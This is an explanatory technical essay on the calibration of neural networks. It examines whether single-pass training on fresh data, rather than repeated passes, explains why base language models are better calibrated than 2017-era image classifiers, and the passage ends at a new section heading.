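# Single-pass training, repeated data and the calibration of neural networks

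## What calibration means and how repeated training could affect it

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a model gives and how often its predictions are right. If a model makes a thousand predictions at 80% and about 800 of them are correct, it is calibrated at that level. Image classifiers give a probability to each category a picture could belong to, and language models similarly give one to each token (a word or word fragment) that could come next in a text.

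In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the image classifiers of the day were overconfident, with calibration errors typically between 4 and 10 percentage points. Small neural networks from a decade earlier did not have this problem. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) present earlier and new evidence that base language models (those with next-token pretraining but no instruction or preference training) mostly don't have it either.

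That is a little odd, because both kinds of network learn by minimizing the same loss. They differ in how often they train on the same data. A pass, or epoch, is one run of training through the whole dataset. The 2017 classifiers often made hundreds of passes over a few tens of thousands of images, while base language models train on most of their text only once. Single-pass training uses each example for only one update. This may be what keeps language models calibrated, or the cause may be something else that changed between 2017 and now.

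### Measuring calibration

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per category, the logit, which can be any size and either sign. A function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The category with the highest probability is the model's prediction, and that probability is its confidence. With two categories, the difference between the logits determines both probabilities. A difference of 2.20 gives a confidence of 90%, and a difference of 1.10 gives 75%.

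Researchers measure calibration on held-out data, meaning data from the same source as the training data but kept out of training. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies, for every confidence level p,

P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p

Nobody can check this directly, since confidence varies continuously and few predictions share exactly the same value. The usual workaround is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size:

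ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total.

Suppose a two-category classifier makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence, and 75 are right. They all fall in one bin, so the ECE is 15 percentage points. If the classifier makes another 100 predictions at 60% confidence and 75 of those are also right, the ECE is still 15 points when each group has its own bin. But if all 200 predictions share one wide bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is zero even though the model is just as miscalibrated.

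Narrow bins have the opposite problem. A bin of ten predictions at 85% can't have an accuracy of 85% (the nearest possible values are 80% and 90%), so even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap of at least 5 points there. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model, with confidences modelled on a real image network, and its standard 15-bin ECE was systematically large. They found that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it harder to show that a model is calibrated. Bins with equal numbers of predictions did better than bins of equal width, but the choice of bins still matters. *V-ECE* (2026) adds that binning scales poorly with the number of categories when calibration is assessed over the whole set of probabilities.

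ECE depends on the bins and the number of test examples, so values from different studies are hard to compare. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, whereas *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) used 100 bins with equal numbers of examples. Comparisons within a single study are much safer when the bins and the number of test examples are the same. ECE also takes absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

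### What log loss adds

Networks train on log loss rather than ECE. Log loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the true answer. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

In the earlier example of 100 predictions at 90%, each of the 75 right answers has a loss of −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. Each of the 25 wrong ones has a loss of −ln 0.1, or 2.303 nats, because the model gave the true answer only 10%. The average loss is 0.655 nats per prediction. It would have been 0.562 if the model had given 75% each time. The difference, 0.092 nats when calculated from the unrounded averages, is the extra loss due to miscalibration.

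Halving every logit, which turns a 90% confidence into 75%, recovers those 0.092 nats without any new knowledge about the images. This is an example of temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one number, the temperature, fitted on held-out data. The ranking of the categories stays the same, so accuracy does too. A single temperature can correct only average over- or underconfidence. For the 200 predictions above, the group at 90% needs a temperature above 1 and the group at 60% needs one below 1, so no single value fixes both.

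The rest of the loss, the 0.562, has nothing to do with calibration. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give an exact identity for the whole:

expected log loss = H(Y | X) + I(Y; X | S) + E[KL(C ‖ S)]

X is the input, Y is the true answer, and S is the set of probabilities the model gives. C is how often each answer actually occurs among all inputs that receive the same S.

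- H(Y | X) is irreducible uncertainty, the entropy that remains even for someone who extracts everything the input has to offer.
- I(Y; X | S) is missed information: what the input could still reveal about the answer once S is known.
- E[KL(C ‖ S)] is calibration error, the extra loss from giving S when the real frequencies are C. Temperature scaling, or any other adjustment of the output probabilities alone, can reduce only this term.

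Suppose that 50 of the 100 images are sharp and the classifier gets all of them right. The other 50 are so blurred that no classifier can do better than a coin toss, and it gets 25 of them right, for a total of 75 as before. The table splits the log loss for this classifier and three others on the same images (small mismatches in the sums are due to rounding).

| Confidence | Irreducible uncertainty | Missed information | Calibration error | Log loss |
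|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every image | 0.347 | 0.216 | 0.092 | 0.655 |
| 75% on every image | 0.347 | 0.216 | 0 | 0.562 |
| 100% on sharp, 50% on blurred | 0.347 | 0 | 0 | 0.347 |
| 100% on sharp, 70% on blurred | 0.347 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.390 |

Suppose further training took a network from 100% confidence on sharp images and 50% on blurred ones to 75% on both. Its confidence would no longer distinguish sharp images from blurred ones, and its held-out log loss would rise from 0.347 to 0.562, but it would still be perfectly calibrated. If its confidence then changed from 75% on both to 100% on sharp images and 70% on blurred ones, the loss would fall by 0.172 while the ECE rose from zero to 10 points. The total loss can therefore change while calibration stays the same, or improve while calibration gets worse.

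Real networks show a milder form of this. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) tracked an image classifier as it trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. After each pass, they fitted a new temperature and used the resulting drop in loss to estimate calibration error. Calibration error and the rest of the loss reached their minima at different points in training, so the pass with the lowest total loss minimized neither.

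Log-loss overfitting occurs when held-out log loss rises while training log loss still falls. Held-out accuracy may keep improving at the same time. Log-loss overfitting is a reason to suspect growing miscalibration, but confirming it requires measuring calibration.

A model can also get a good calibration score without predicting well. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe a case with two equally common inputs, one with a 90% chance of a positive label and the other with a 10% chance. A model that predicts 50% for both is perfectly calibrated, but its expected log loss is 0.368 nats per prediction higher than if it predicted the true probabilities. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) describes the language-model equivalent, a predictor that ignores the context and always assigns each token its overall frequency in the text. It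 would be fully calibrated but useless. An ECE therefore means little unless it is reported with accuracy or log loss.

The calibration term in the identity covers the probabilities of all categories, whereas the usual ECE covers only the highest. This difference hardly matters with two categories, but a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and the model could be well calibrated for its most probable token and poorly calibrated for the rest.

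### The hypothesis and its rivals

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) contrasts older image classifiers with models trained on massive datasets. The older classifiers fitted small datasets completely, so reducing the training loss was very different from reducing the loss on new data. With massive datasets the two are nearly the same, so the models should be calibrated on new data as well. The paper mentions the one-epoch training of many large language models as a setting where it is reasonable to ignore the difference.

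One could test this by training two copies of the same network on data from the same source, for the same number of updates. One copy would see only fresh examples, and the other would make repeated passes over a fixed set. If the hypothesis is right, the second copy would end with the higher held-out ECE, and the difference would grow with the number of passes. If the copy trained on fresh data were just as overconfident, the single pass would not be the explanation.

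When testing the effect of repeated data, it is important to fix the number of updates, because extra passes over the same data also mean extra updates. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), for instance, calibration error rose when a language model was fine-tuned for three or five passes over its data instead of one, but the extra updates could have contributed to the rise.

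The generalization gap links the number of training passes to calibration. It is the difference between a model's error (or loss) on its training data and on held-out data. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) propose that networks are nearly always calibrated on their training data, and that the difference between training and held-out ECE is no larger than the generalization gap in error. If so, a classifier with 2% error on training data and 10% on held-out data should have a held-out ECE of at most about 8 percentage points. The paper presents this as an empirical pattern with exceptions.

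It is also only an upper limit, so a model with a large gap could still be well calibrated. If the gap is what matters, the number of passes is only a proxy for it. Four passes over an enormous dataset might produce almost no gap and do no harm, while a hundred passes over a small one would do harm.

Several other things changed between the 2017 classifiers and today's language models, and any of them might account for some of the difference.

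The most obvious difference is architecture. The 2017 image networks were convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the picture, while language models are mostly transformers. Minderer and colleagues found that the best-calibrated image models of 2021 were non-convolutional, including transformers, and they suspect that architecture is a large part of the reason.

Dataset size is harder to separate from repetition, because at a fixed number of updates a larger dataset means fewer passes. They still differ, since dataset size is the number of distinct examples a network sees and repetition is how often it sees each one. Minderer and colleagues found no consistent effect of pretraining dataset size on calibration. This is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis that dataset size affects calibration, and weaker evidence against the hypothesis that single-pass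 training does.

Regularization techniques, which restrain a network from fitting its training data too closely, may also affect calibration. Guo and colleagues found that calibration worsened as they reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but they did not claim that one caused the other. It is debatable whether this is a rival explanation, because if weight decay helps by narrowing the generalization gap, it works through the same mechanism as single-pass training.

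Label noise, meaning wrong answers in the training data, can push calibration in either direction. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) analyzes an idealized case in which a network memorizes one noisy label for every possible input. Its confidence is then 100% everywhere, so its ECE equals its error rate. If real networks behave this way, repetition would add to the effect of noise by giving a network more chances to memorize the wrong labels.

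But the experiments in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) found the opposite. With clean labels, average confidence was 6.6 points above accuracy. With 10% of labels corrupted at random it was 4.6 points below, and with 40% corrupted it was 24.3 points below. At the 10% level the ECE was almost the same as with clean labels (6.4% against 7.0%), even though the model had gone from overconfident to underconfident. The training procedure also fitted its temperatures on corrupted labels, which could lower confidence on its own, and no run separates this effect from that of training the model on corrupted labels.

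A model can be overconfident without memorizing its training data. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that logistic regression is overconfident even when the data follow a logistic model and the examples far outnumber the parameters. A network that sees every example once could therefore still be somewhat overconfident, so the hypothesis is best read as a claim about how much overconfidence repetition adds.

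## Image classifiers trained for hundreds of passes

The networks behind the 2017 result were trained for hundreds of passes over their data. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections that make it practical to train so many layers, on 45,000 images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. It classified 72% of the test images correctly and had an ECE of 16.53%. LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, classified only 55% correctly, but its ECE was 4.85%.

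Temperature scaling cut the ResNet's ECE to 1.26% and its log loss from 1.50 to 1.04 nats, so almost a third of the loss came from logits that were too large. LeNet's log loss fell only from 1.664 to 1.656 nats.

The table adds a CIFAR-10 network and two networks trained on much larger datasets, ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) and SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs). An overconfident network's ECE can't exceed its error rate, because confidence can't go above 100%. The last column therefore shows how close each network came to the worst overconfidence possible at its accuracy.

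| Dataset (training images) | Network | Test error | ECE | ECE ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (45,000) | LeNet, 5 layers | 44.92% | 4.85% | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 (45,000) | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.83% | 16.53% | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 (45,000) | ResNet, 110 layers | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.74 |
| ImageNet (1.3 million) | ResNet, 152 layers | 22.31% | 5.48% | 0.25 |
| SVHN (598,388) | ResNet, 152 layers | 1.98% | 0.44% | 0.22 |

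The ResNets trained on the two large datasets were much further from the ceiling than those trained on CIFAR, as we would expect if repetition causes overconfidence and the larger datasets meant fewer passes. This evidence is only suggestive, because the images, the number of categories and the networks also differed.

### Log loss rises while accuracy improves

Guo and colleagues also followed a 110-layer ResNet as it trained on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, a technique that skips layers at random. They kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, high for the first 250 passes. They then divided it by ten, and test error and test log loss both dropped immediately. Over the rest of training, which included another tenfold cut at pass 375, the network overfitted to log loss while test error fell from 29% to 27%.

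The network made fewer mistakes while its probabilities got worse. Direct evidence of miscalibration also comes from CIFAR-100, where the temperature needed to correct the network rose throughout training. This means that its logits were growing faster than its accuracy justified. The finished stochastic-depth network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.67%.

### Why confidence outgrows accuracy

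Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Guo and colleagues gave this explanation in words, and a toy case with two categories makes it exact.

Suppose the predicted category's logit always exceeds the other one by s. The confidence is then sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s). If a fraction a of the predictions are right, the average log loss is

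L(s) = a ln(1 + e^−s) + (1 − a) ln(1 + e^s)

The first term comes from the right predictions and shrinks as s grows. The second comes from the wrong ones and grows with s. The slope of the sum is

dL/ds = sigmoid(s) − a

Increasing s lowers the loss when confidence is below accuracy and raises it when confidence is above accuracy. The loss is lowest when the confidence, sigmoid(s), equals the accuracy, a, which is when the classifier is calibrated.

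When a = 1, however, the slope is sigmoid(s) − 1, which is negative for every finite s, so the loss has no minimum and larger logits always lower it.

A network that has fitted its training set completely has an accuracy of a = 1 on that set, but a lower accuracy on held-out data. The table uses a held-out accuracy of 0.73, close to that of the 110-layer ResNet.

| s | Confidence | Training loss (a = 1) | Held-out loss (a = 0.73) | Held-out ECE |
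|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 73.0% | 0.315 | 0.583 | 0 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.667 | 15.1 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 1.357 | 26.3 points |
| 10 | above 99.99% | below 0.001 | 2.700 | 27.0 points |

From the first row to the third, the training loss falls by 0.308 nats and the held-out loss more than doubles, but the predicted classes stay the same. The second row is close to the real ResNet, whose average confidence was roughly 89% (its accuracy plus its ECE, assuming it was overconfident throughout). The ECE hardly changes between the last two rows because it has nearly reached its upper limit, the error rate. The log loss has no upper limit and keeps rising by about 0.27 nats for each unit of s.

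The growth slows as s increases because the training slope shrinks roughly in proportion to e^−s, so each further unit of s takes longer than the last. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) analyzes this for linear classifiers whose training examples a straight boundary can separate perfectly. The size of the weights grows without limit, but only as the logarithm of the number of updates. The held-out loss also grows logarithmically if the boundary that training converges to misclassifies at least one held-out example.

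Meanwhile the direction of the weights, which determines where the boundary lies, slowly converges to the one that gives the widest margin between the categories. Errors on new data can therefore become rarer while the loss on the remaining errors grows, as in the CIFAR-100 training curve. Deep networks trained with weight decay and a changing learning rate differ greatly from the theorem's setting, so the theorem shows that this pattern can arise but doesn't establish why it arose in 2017.

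Berta and colleagues analyze a linear classifier for two categories with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. In their model, the direction of the weight vector determines the error rate, and its length determines the confidence. For any direction that does better than chance, exactly one length gives perfect calibration. Temperature scaling changes only the length, so it can remove all calibration error in this model. This may be why adjusting a single number removed so much of the ResNet's miscalibration.

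### Confidence in wrong answers

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, studied how this happens inside a real network. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 passes, or about 123,000 updates. They randomly cropped and flipped the images, so each image varied slightly between passes. They divided the learning rate by ten after pass 150 and again after pass 250.

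After pass 150, test log loss and ECE both rose. The loss kept falling on test images that the network classified correctly, so the whole increase in loss came from the images it got wrong. As in the toy case, the network's probabilities became more concentrated on both groups, and this added confidence lowered the loss on correct predictions but raised it on wrong ones.

By pass 300 the network classified every training image correctly, but over the next 50 passes its confidence on still more of them rose into the highest bin. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to growing weights, because larger weights produce larger logits, and the training loss approaches zero only as the logits grow without limit.

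To restrain that growth, they replaced log loss with focal loss, −(1 − p)^γ ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true answer and γ is a positive constant. The extra factor makes updates smaller for examples where p is already high. The focal-loss networks had larger last-layer weights than the log-loss network at first, but smaller ones after a crossover between passes 150 and 250, around the time that the log-loss network was becoming miscalibrated. With the version they recommend, which adjusts γ for each example, the network finished with an ECE of 1.55%, compared with 4.35% for log loss. The error rates were almost identical (4.98% and 4.95%).

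Both networks were trained for 350 passes over the same images, so hundreds of passes don't necessarily produce a high ECE. The comparison is weaker evidence about weight growth, because focal loss generally favours a confidence below the true probability and so would lower an overconfident network's confidence whatever the cause.

I find their linear experiment less convincing.

One experiment used a logistic regression with two weights and 4,000 training points, 10% of them with labels flipped at random. Log loss produced much larger weights than focal loss, and the log-loss model made nearly all of its mistakes with confidence above 90%. But two weights can't memorize the flipped labels, so the loss has its minimum at finite weights. The flipped labels also mean that even a calibrated model would make many of its mistakes at around 90% confidence.

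### Stopping earlier

If the overconfidence builds up late in training, the obvious remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network from whichever pass did best on a validation set (held-out data reserved for such choices). Mukhoti and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the pass for their log-loss network and compared each with training to the end.

| Version kept | Pass | Test error | Test ECE |
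|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation ECE | 151 | 7.34% | 1.69% |
| Lowest validation log loss | 153 | 6.69% | 2.28% |
| Lowest validation error | 344 | 5.00% | 4.46% |
| Last pass | 350 | 4.95% | 4.35% |

Stopping at pass 151 reduces the ECE by more than half, but the network then makes about 50% more mistakes than it would at the end of training. Getting good probabilities straight from the network therefore means giving up accuracy.

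The first row also bears on the single-pass hypothesis, because this network had already seen every training image about 150 times and its ECE was only 1.69%. The ECE began to rise just after the learning rate was cut. Similarly, the log loss on CIFAR-100 began to overfit only after the cut at pass 250. Large updates probably keep a network from fitting its training images closely, so the generalization gap stays fairly small however many passes it makes, and smaller updates then let it fit the details. If so, when the gap opens depends on the learning rate as well as the number of passes.

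The trade-off mostly disappears if temperature scaling will be applied after training. Berta and colleagues recommend choosing the pass with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling. This criterion ignores miscalibration that a temperature can fix later, and it usually selects a later pass than ordinary log loss does. They showed calibration error and the rest of the loss reaching their minima at different times in a CIFAR-10 run, where they left out weight decay to exaggerate the effect. In their main benchmark, they used weight decay and trained each network ten times per dataset, for 300 passes each time.

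On CIFAR-100, choosing the training pass by their rule gave an 18-layer ResNet an average test log loss of 0.983, against 1.015 when choosing by ordinary log loss. Both figures are after temperature scaling, and accuracy was about the same (73.0% and 73.2%). On CIFAR-10, the rule lowered the loss from 0.161 to 0.154 and raised accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1%. On SVHN, it made almost no difference. The gains are small, but on the two CIFAR datasets they show that the network was still learning something useful after its ordinary log loss reached its minimum.

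*Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) had already reported that the fitted temperature increases with the number of passes. It also found that choosing a model by its performance after corrections such as temperature scaling and weight averaging works better than choosing it by its performance before them, except on some datasets with clean labels. Its explanation is mainly that networks learn spurious patterns from mislabelled examples. Label noise may therefore account for part of the late rise in loss, along with the growth in confidence seen in the toy case.

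Whether calibration peaks first can depend on how many input features are informative. Berta and colleagues analyzed logistic regression theoretically, varying the strength of regularization instead of the number of passes, with stronger regularization corresponding to an earlier stop. Calibration peaked first when most features were about equally informative, a case they liken to image classification. When only a few features were informative, the order was usually reversed.

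In their experiments on tabular data, using log loss to decide when to stop training gave the earliest stopping point on average, while using accuracy gave a late one. This held for both boosted decision trees and neural networks, so the difference isn't limited to images or deep networks.

### What the 2017 experiments varied

Guo and colleagues looked for causes of miscalibration by varying depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay. ECE rose as ResNets got deeper, with the width fixed at 64 filters per layer, and as they got wider, with the depth fixed at 14 layers. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to make it easier to train, raised the ECE of a six-layer convolutional network while slightly improving its accuracy. Increasing weight decay continued to improve ECE well past the amount that gave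 the best accuracy.

All four results are compatible with the logit-growth mechanism. A bigger network fits its training set more easily, batch normalization helps it do so, and weight decay penalizes the large weights that high confidence requires. But Guo and colleagues wrote that they "cannot claim causality", and they didn't vary the number of passes on its own. Their training curve doesn't isolate the effect of passes either, because the number of updates, the learning rate and the fit to the training data changed at the same time.

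Their results do count against the rival explanation that convolution caused the miscalibration. A document classifier that averages word vectors, trained on 9,034 news articles, had an ECE of 8.02%, and recurrent networks trained on movie reviews had ECEs of 6.6% to 6.7%. Mukhoti and colleagues later measured an ECE of 10.16% for a transformer trained to translate English into German. Its fitted temperature was 1.2, which means it was also overconfident. Miscalibration did not always take hundreds of passes either, since their own recurrent network for movie reviews had an ECE of 7.37% after at most 25 passes over 6,920 training sentences.

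The overconfidence was reproducible. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-100 with log loss, the ECEs ranged from 15.33% to 20.98%. The cause of the overconfidence is less settled. *h-calibration* (2025) still describes its link with overfitting as "hypothesised or empirically observed", and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites the 2017 finding alongside the proof by Bai and colleagues that excess parameters aren't the only source of overconfidence.

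The finding that image classifiers are overconfident no longer holds in general. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current-generation models are consistently underconfident on data similar to their training data.

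## The same networks trained on fresh and on reused images

In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) compared networks with the number of updates held fixed, which the 2017 training curves did not do. They trained two copies of each network with the same code, learning rates and batch size. One copy was trained for 100 passes over 50,000 images, and the other for a single pass over 5 million.

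They wanted to explain accuracy, and their main measure was the soft-error, which is one minus the probability given to the true answer, averaged over the test images. The two copies usually had similar soft-errors, often within 3 percentage points of each other across 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures. But the test log losses of the two copies of a ResNet-18 diverged drastically. They attributed this to the weights, and hence the logits, growing without limit on the reused images, while the probabilities of the copy trained on fresh images stayed spread out.

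Two networks can have nearly the same soft-error but different log losses, as these did. Suppose a two-category classifier is certain and right on 60% of images, and is 50% confident on the other 40%, where it is right half the time. Its accuracy is 80%, its soft-error is 20%, its log loss is 0.277 nats and its calibration is perfect. A second classifier is 99.9% confident on every image and is also right 80% of the time. Its soft-error is again 20%, but its log loss is 1.38 nats and its ECE is 19.9 points. So the networks could differ greatly in calibration despite their similar soft-error, and the difference in log loss suggested that they did.

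### Making five million images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi made a larger dataset, CIFAR-5m. They generated 6 million images with a diffusion model (a generator that turns random noise into images) trained on CIFAR-10, and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. They set aside 5 million images for training and the rest for testing.

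CIFAR-5m is a usable but inferior substitute for CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 CIFAR-5m images misclassified 11.0% of the real CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 5.0% for one trained on CIFAR-10. The network trained on real images did slightly better even on the CIFAR-5m test set (9.6% error against 10.6%), so the synthetic images seem to be less useful for training.

Nakkiran and colleagues also trained networks to tell hunting dogs from birds in real photographs. They had 155,000 photographs, too few for a true single pass, so they compared 120 passes over 10,000 of them with just under 8 passes over the full set, randomly cropping and flipping the images each time. The two copies again had similar test errors. They didn't measure calibration in this experiment.

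### A million images once, or ten thousand a hundred times

Carrell and colleagues used CIFAR-5m to compare the calibration of networks trained on fresh and on reused images. Most of their experiments used only two of the ten categories, cars and trucks. They trained one network for 100 passes over 10,000 images and another of the same kind for a single pass over 1 million images. Each network therefore processed a million images, counting repeats, and with equal batch sizes both received the same number of updates. The researchers tested both on 10,000 held-out images.

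The main network was a small Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Its ECE on the training images went to zero whether those images were fresh or reused. On held-out images, the ECE was similar in both cases until about batch 500. After that, the ECE of the network trained on reused images climbed towards its test error, while that of the network trained on fresh images went to zero.

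Carrell and colleagues also compared the arms at similar test errors, by taking the fresh network at earlier points in its training. This comparison helps show whether the reused arm, which had far fewer distinct images to learn from, was badly calibrated only because it was less accurate. The fresh network's ECE stayed at or below about 5 percentage points over a wide range of test errors, so it was well calibrated even when it still made many mistakes. (The paper's text calls this quantity "test error", but its figure shows ECE.)

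They followed one Vision Transformer in the reused arm more closely, with reliability diagrams at three points:

- At batch 608 the test error was still above 20%, but the ECE was below 5 points on both training and test images.
- By batch 992 the test error had fallen further and the test ECE had begun to rise. The network now gave most of its predictions a confidence of 90% or more.
- By batch 4032 the training error and training ECE were approaching zero. Most predictions were in the top confidence bin, and the test ECE was close to the test error, which is about as overconfident as a network can get.

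The paper doesn't give the batch size. If it was 128, as in the Deep Bootstrap experiments, a pass over 10,000 images takes 79 batches, and the snapshots fall at roughly passes 8, 13 and 51. On that assumption the network was still well calibrated after seeing every image about eight times. (There is also some doubt about the dataset for this run, since the introduction gives CIFAR-10 and the description of the methods gives CIFAR-5m.)

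Carrell and colleagues kept the learning rate constant when training their Vision Transformers. In the older experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the problem began just after a cut in the learning rate, but evidently it can also occur without one.

A theoretical result for a much simpler model shows the same pattern. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) considers data that follow a logistic model with more parameters than the data can determine. Gradient descent gives a calibrated classifier if stopped early, but not if it runs indefinitely.

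### Splitting the test ECE in two

Carrell and colleagues organize these results with an inequality:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

They call the last term the calibration generalization gap. The inequality holds for any two numbers, so it doesn't explain anything by itself. The explanation depends on the two empirical claims mentioned earlier, that training ECE is close to zero in most supervised settings where networks train with log loss, and that the calibration generalization gap is no larger than the ordinary generalization gap in error.

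Why should the second claim hold? A short calculation helps. Suppose the first claim holds exactly, so that average confidence on the training images equals training accuracy, and suppose the network is overconfident at every confidence level on test images. Its test ECE is then its average test confidence minus its test accuracy, which can be rewritten as

test ECE = (training accuracy − test accuracy) − (training confidence − test confidence)

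The first bracket is the generalization gap. The second is how much less confident the network is on new images than on its training images. If accuracy falls from 98% to 90% and confidence falls from 98% to 96%, the ECE is 8 − 2 = 6 points. The network would be calibrated if its confidence also fell by 8 points. The bound holds as long as the network is, on average, no more confident on new images than on its training images, as one would expect. At batch 4032, the network was almost as confident on new images as on its training images, so the calibration error was nearly as large as the generalization gap.

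This calculation assumes overconfidence. An underconfident network could break the bound if its confidence fell by more than twice the drop in accuracy.

Carrell and colleagues found that the bound held throughout training for every kind of network they tried: ResNets, Vision Transformers, AlexNet, DenseNet, plain convolutional networks, and MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolution nor attention, the transformer's mechanism for combining information from different positions). The two gaps rose together, roughly in a straight line. The pattern was the same with all ten categories of CIFAR-5m and 25,000 training images. Architecture may still affect calibration by changing the size of the generalization gap.

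The two claims remain informal. Carrell and colleagues write that they can't yet define "most" settings or say how close to zero is close enough.

There are proofs of related statements, but not of the second claim itself. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) shows that binned ECE is similar on training and test data if the network's behaviour on the two is similar in a strong statistical sense. This helps with the networks trained on fresh images, but it doesn't apply to a network that classifies all its training images correctly and many test images wrongly, because its behaviour on the two differs too much.

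Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, avoid bins altogether. For two categories, they measure calibration by

smCE = sup_h E[ h(f(X)) × (Y − f(X)) ]

where f(X) is the predicted probability that the label Y is 1. The function h weights predictions according to that probability. It has to stay between −1 and 1 and can't change faster than the probability does, so a tiny change in a prediction can't cause a jump in the score, as it can with ECE. If the model is calibrated, the expectation is zero for every h. They prove that the error on new data is at most the error on the training data plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows.

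But their extra term depends on how rich the whole class of possible predictors is, not on the error gap of the trained network. Nakkiran and colleagues had already noted that bounds of this general type tend to be vacuous for modern networks. So the theorem supports the form of the decomposition, but the useful part, that the ordinary error gap is the limit, remains an observation.

### When calibration fails on the training set

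The first claim is easy to justify at the end of training. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) prove that once a network with K categories classifies every training image correctly, its training ECE is at most (K − 1) times the average of e^−m, where m is the true category's logit minus the highest other logit. With two categories and m = 5 for every image, this bound is about 0.7 percentage points. Further training increases m, so the training ECE keeps shrinking.

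Morosini and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 and found that training ECE started low, rose, and later fell again. This happened with several optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into updates). This result conflicts with the stronger version of the claim, in which training ECE stays near zero throughout training.

Their results on test images mostly fit the decomposition. With the Muon optimizer, training ECE dropped to almost zero while test ECE stayed high. They also trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 updates, fewer than 30 passes, and kept the version that did best on validation data. Its test ECE was 8.1% with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and 2.0% with sharpness-aware minimization, which favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. The number of passes therefore doesn't determine the ECE. Test error also fell,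 from 24.8% to 15.0%, so a smaller generalization gap may explain the lower ECE.

*A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a much clearer exception. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can influence a model by clipping each example's gradient to a maximum size and adding random noise to the updates. One would expect this to prevent memorization and therefore help calibration.

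They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to judge whether a sentence answers a question. The gap between training and test ECE was smaller with private training than with ordinary training, but the private model's training and test ECE were both high. It had a test error of 15.0% and an ECE of 14.9%, so it was nearly as overconfident as a model with that error rate can be. The ordinary model had an error of 8.6% and an ECE of 2.8%.

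Zhang and colleagues traced much of the problem to the clipping. When they removed it and kept only the noise, the ECE fell sharply. They also stopped ordinary training early to match the private models' accuracy, and a large difference in ECE remained, so lower accuracy wasn't the explanation.

The two-category toy case suggests how clipping could do this. Each right prediction pushes the logit difference up by 1 − c, where c is the confidence, and each wrong one pushes it down by c, so the pushes normally balance when confidence equals accuracy. If the accuracy is 85% and clipping caps every push at 0.1, each wrong prediction pushes down by only 0.1 instead of c. The balance becomes 0.85 × (1 − c) = 0.15 × 0.1, which gives a confidence of 98.2%. The model is then overconfident by 13 points on its training data, and more fresh data would not fix this.

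Private training changes the updates so much that it arguably falls outside the "most settings" of the original claim. Still, it shows that a small generalization gap isn't enough for calibration. The single-pass hypothesis also depends on the model being calibrated on its training data.

### Passes or distinct images?

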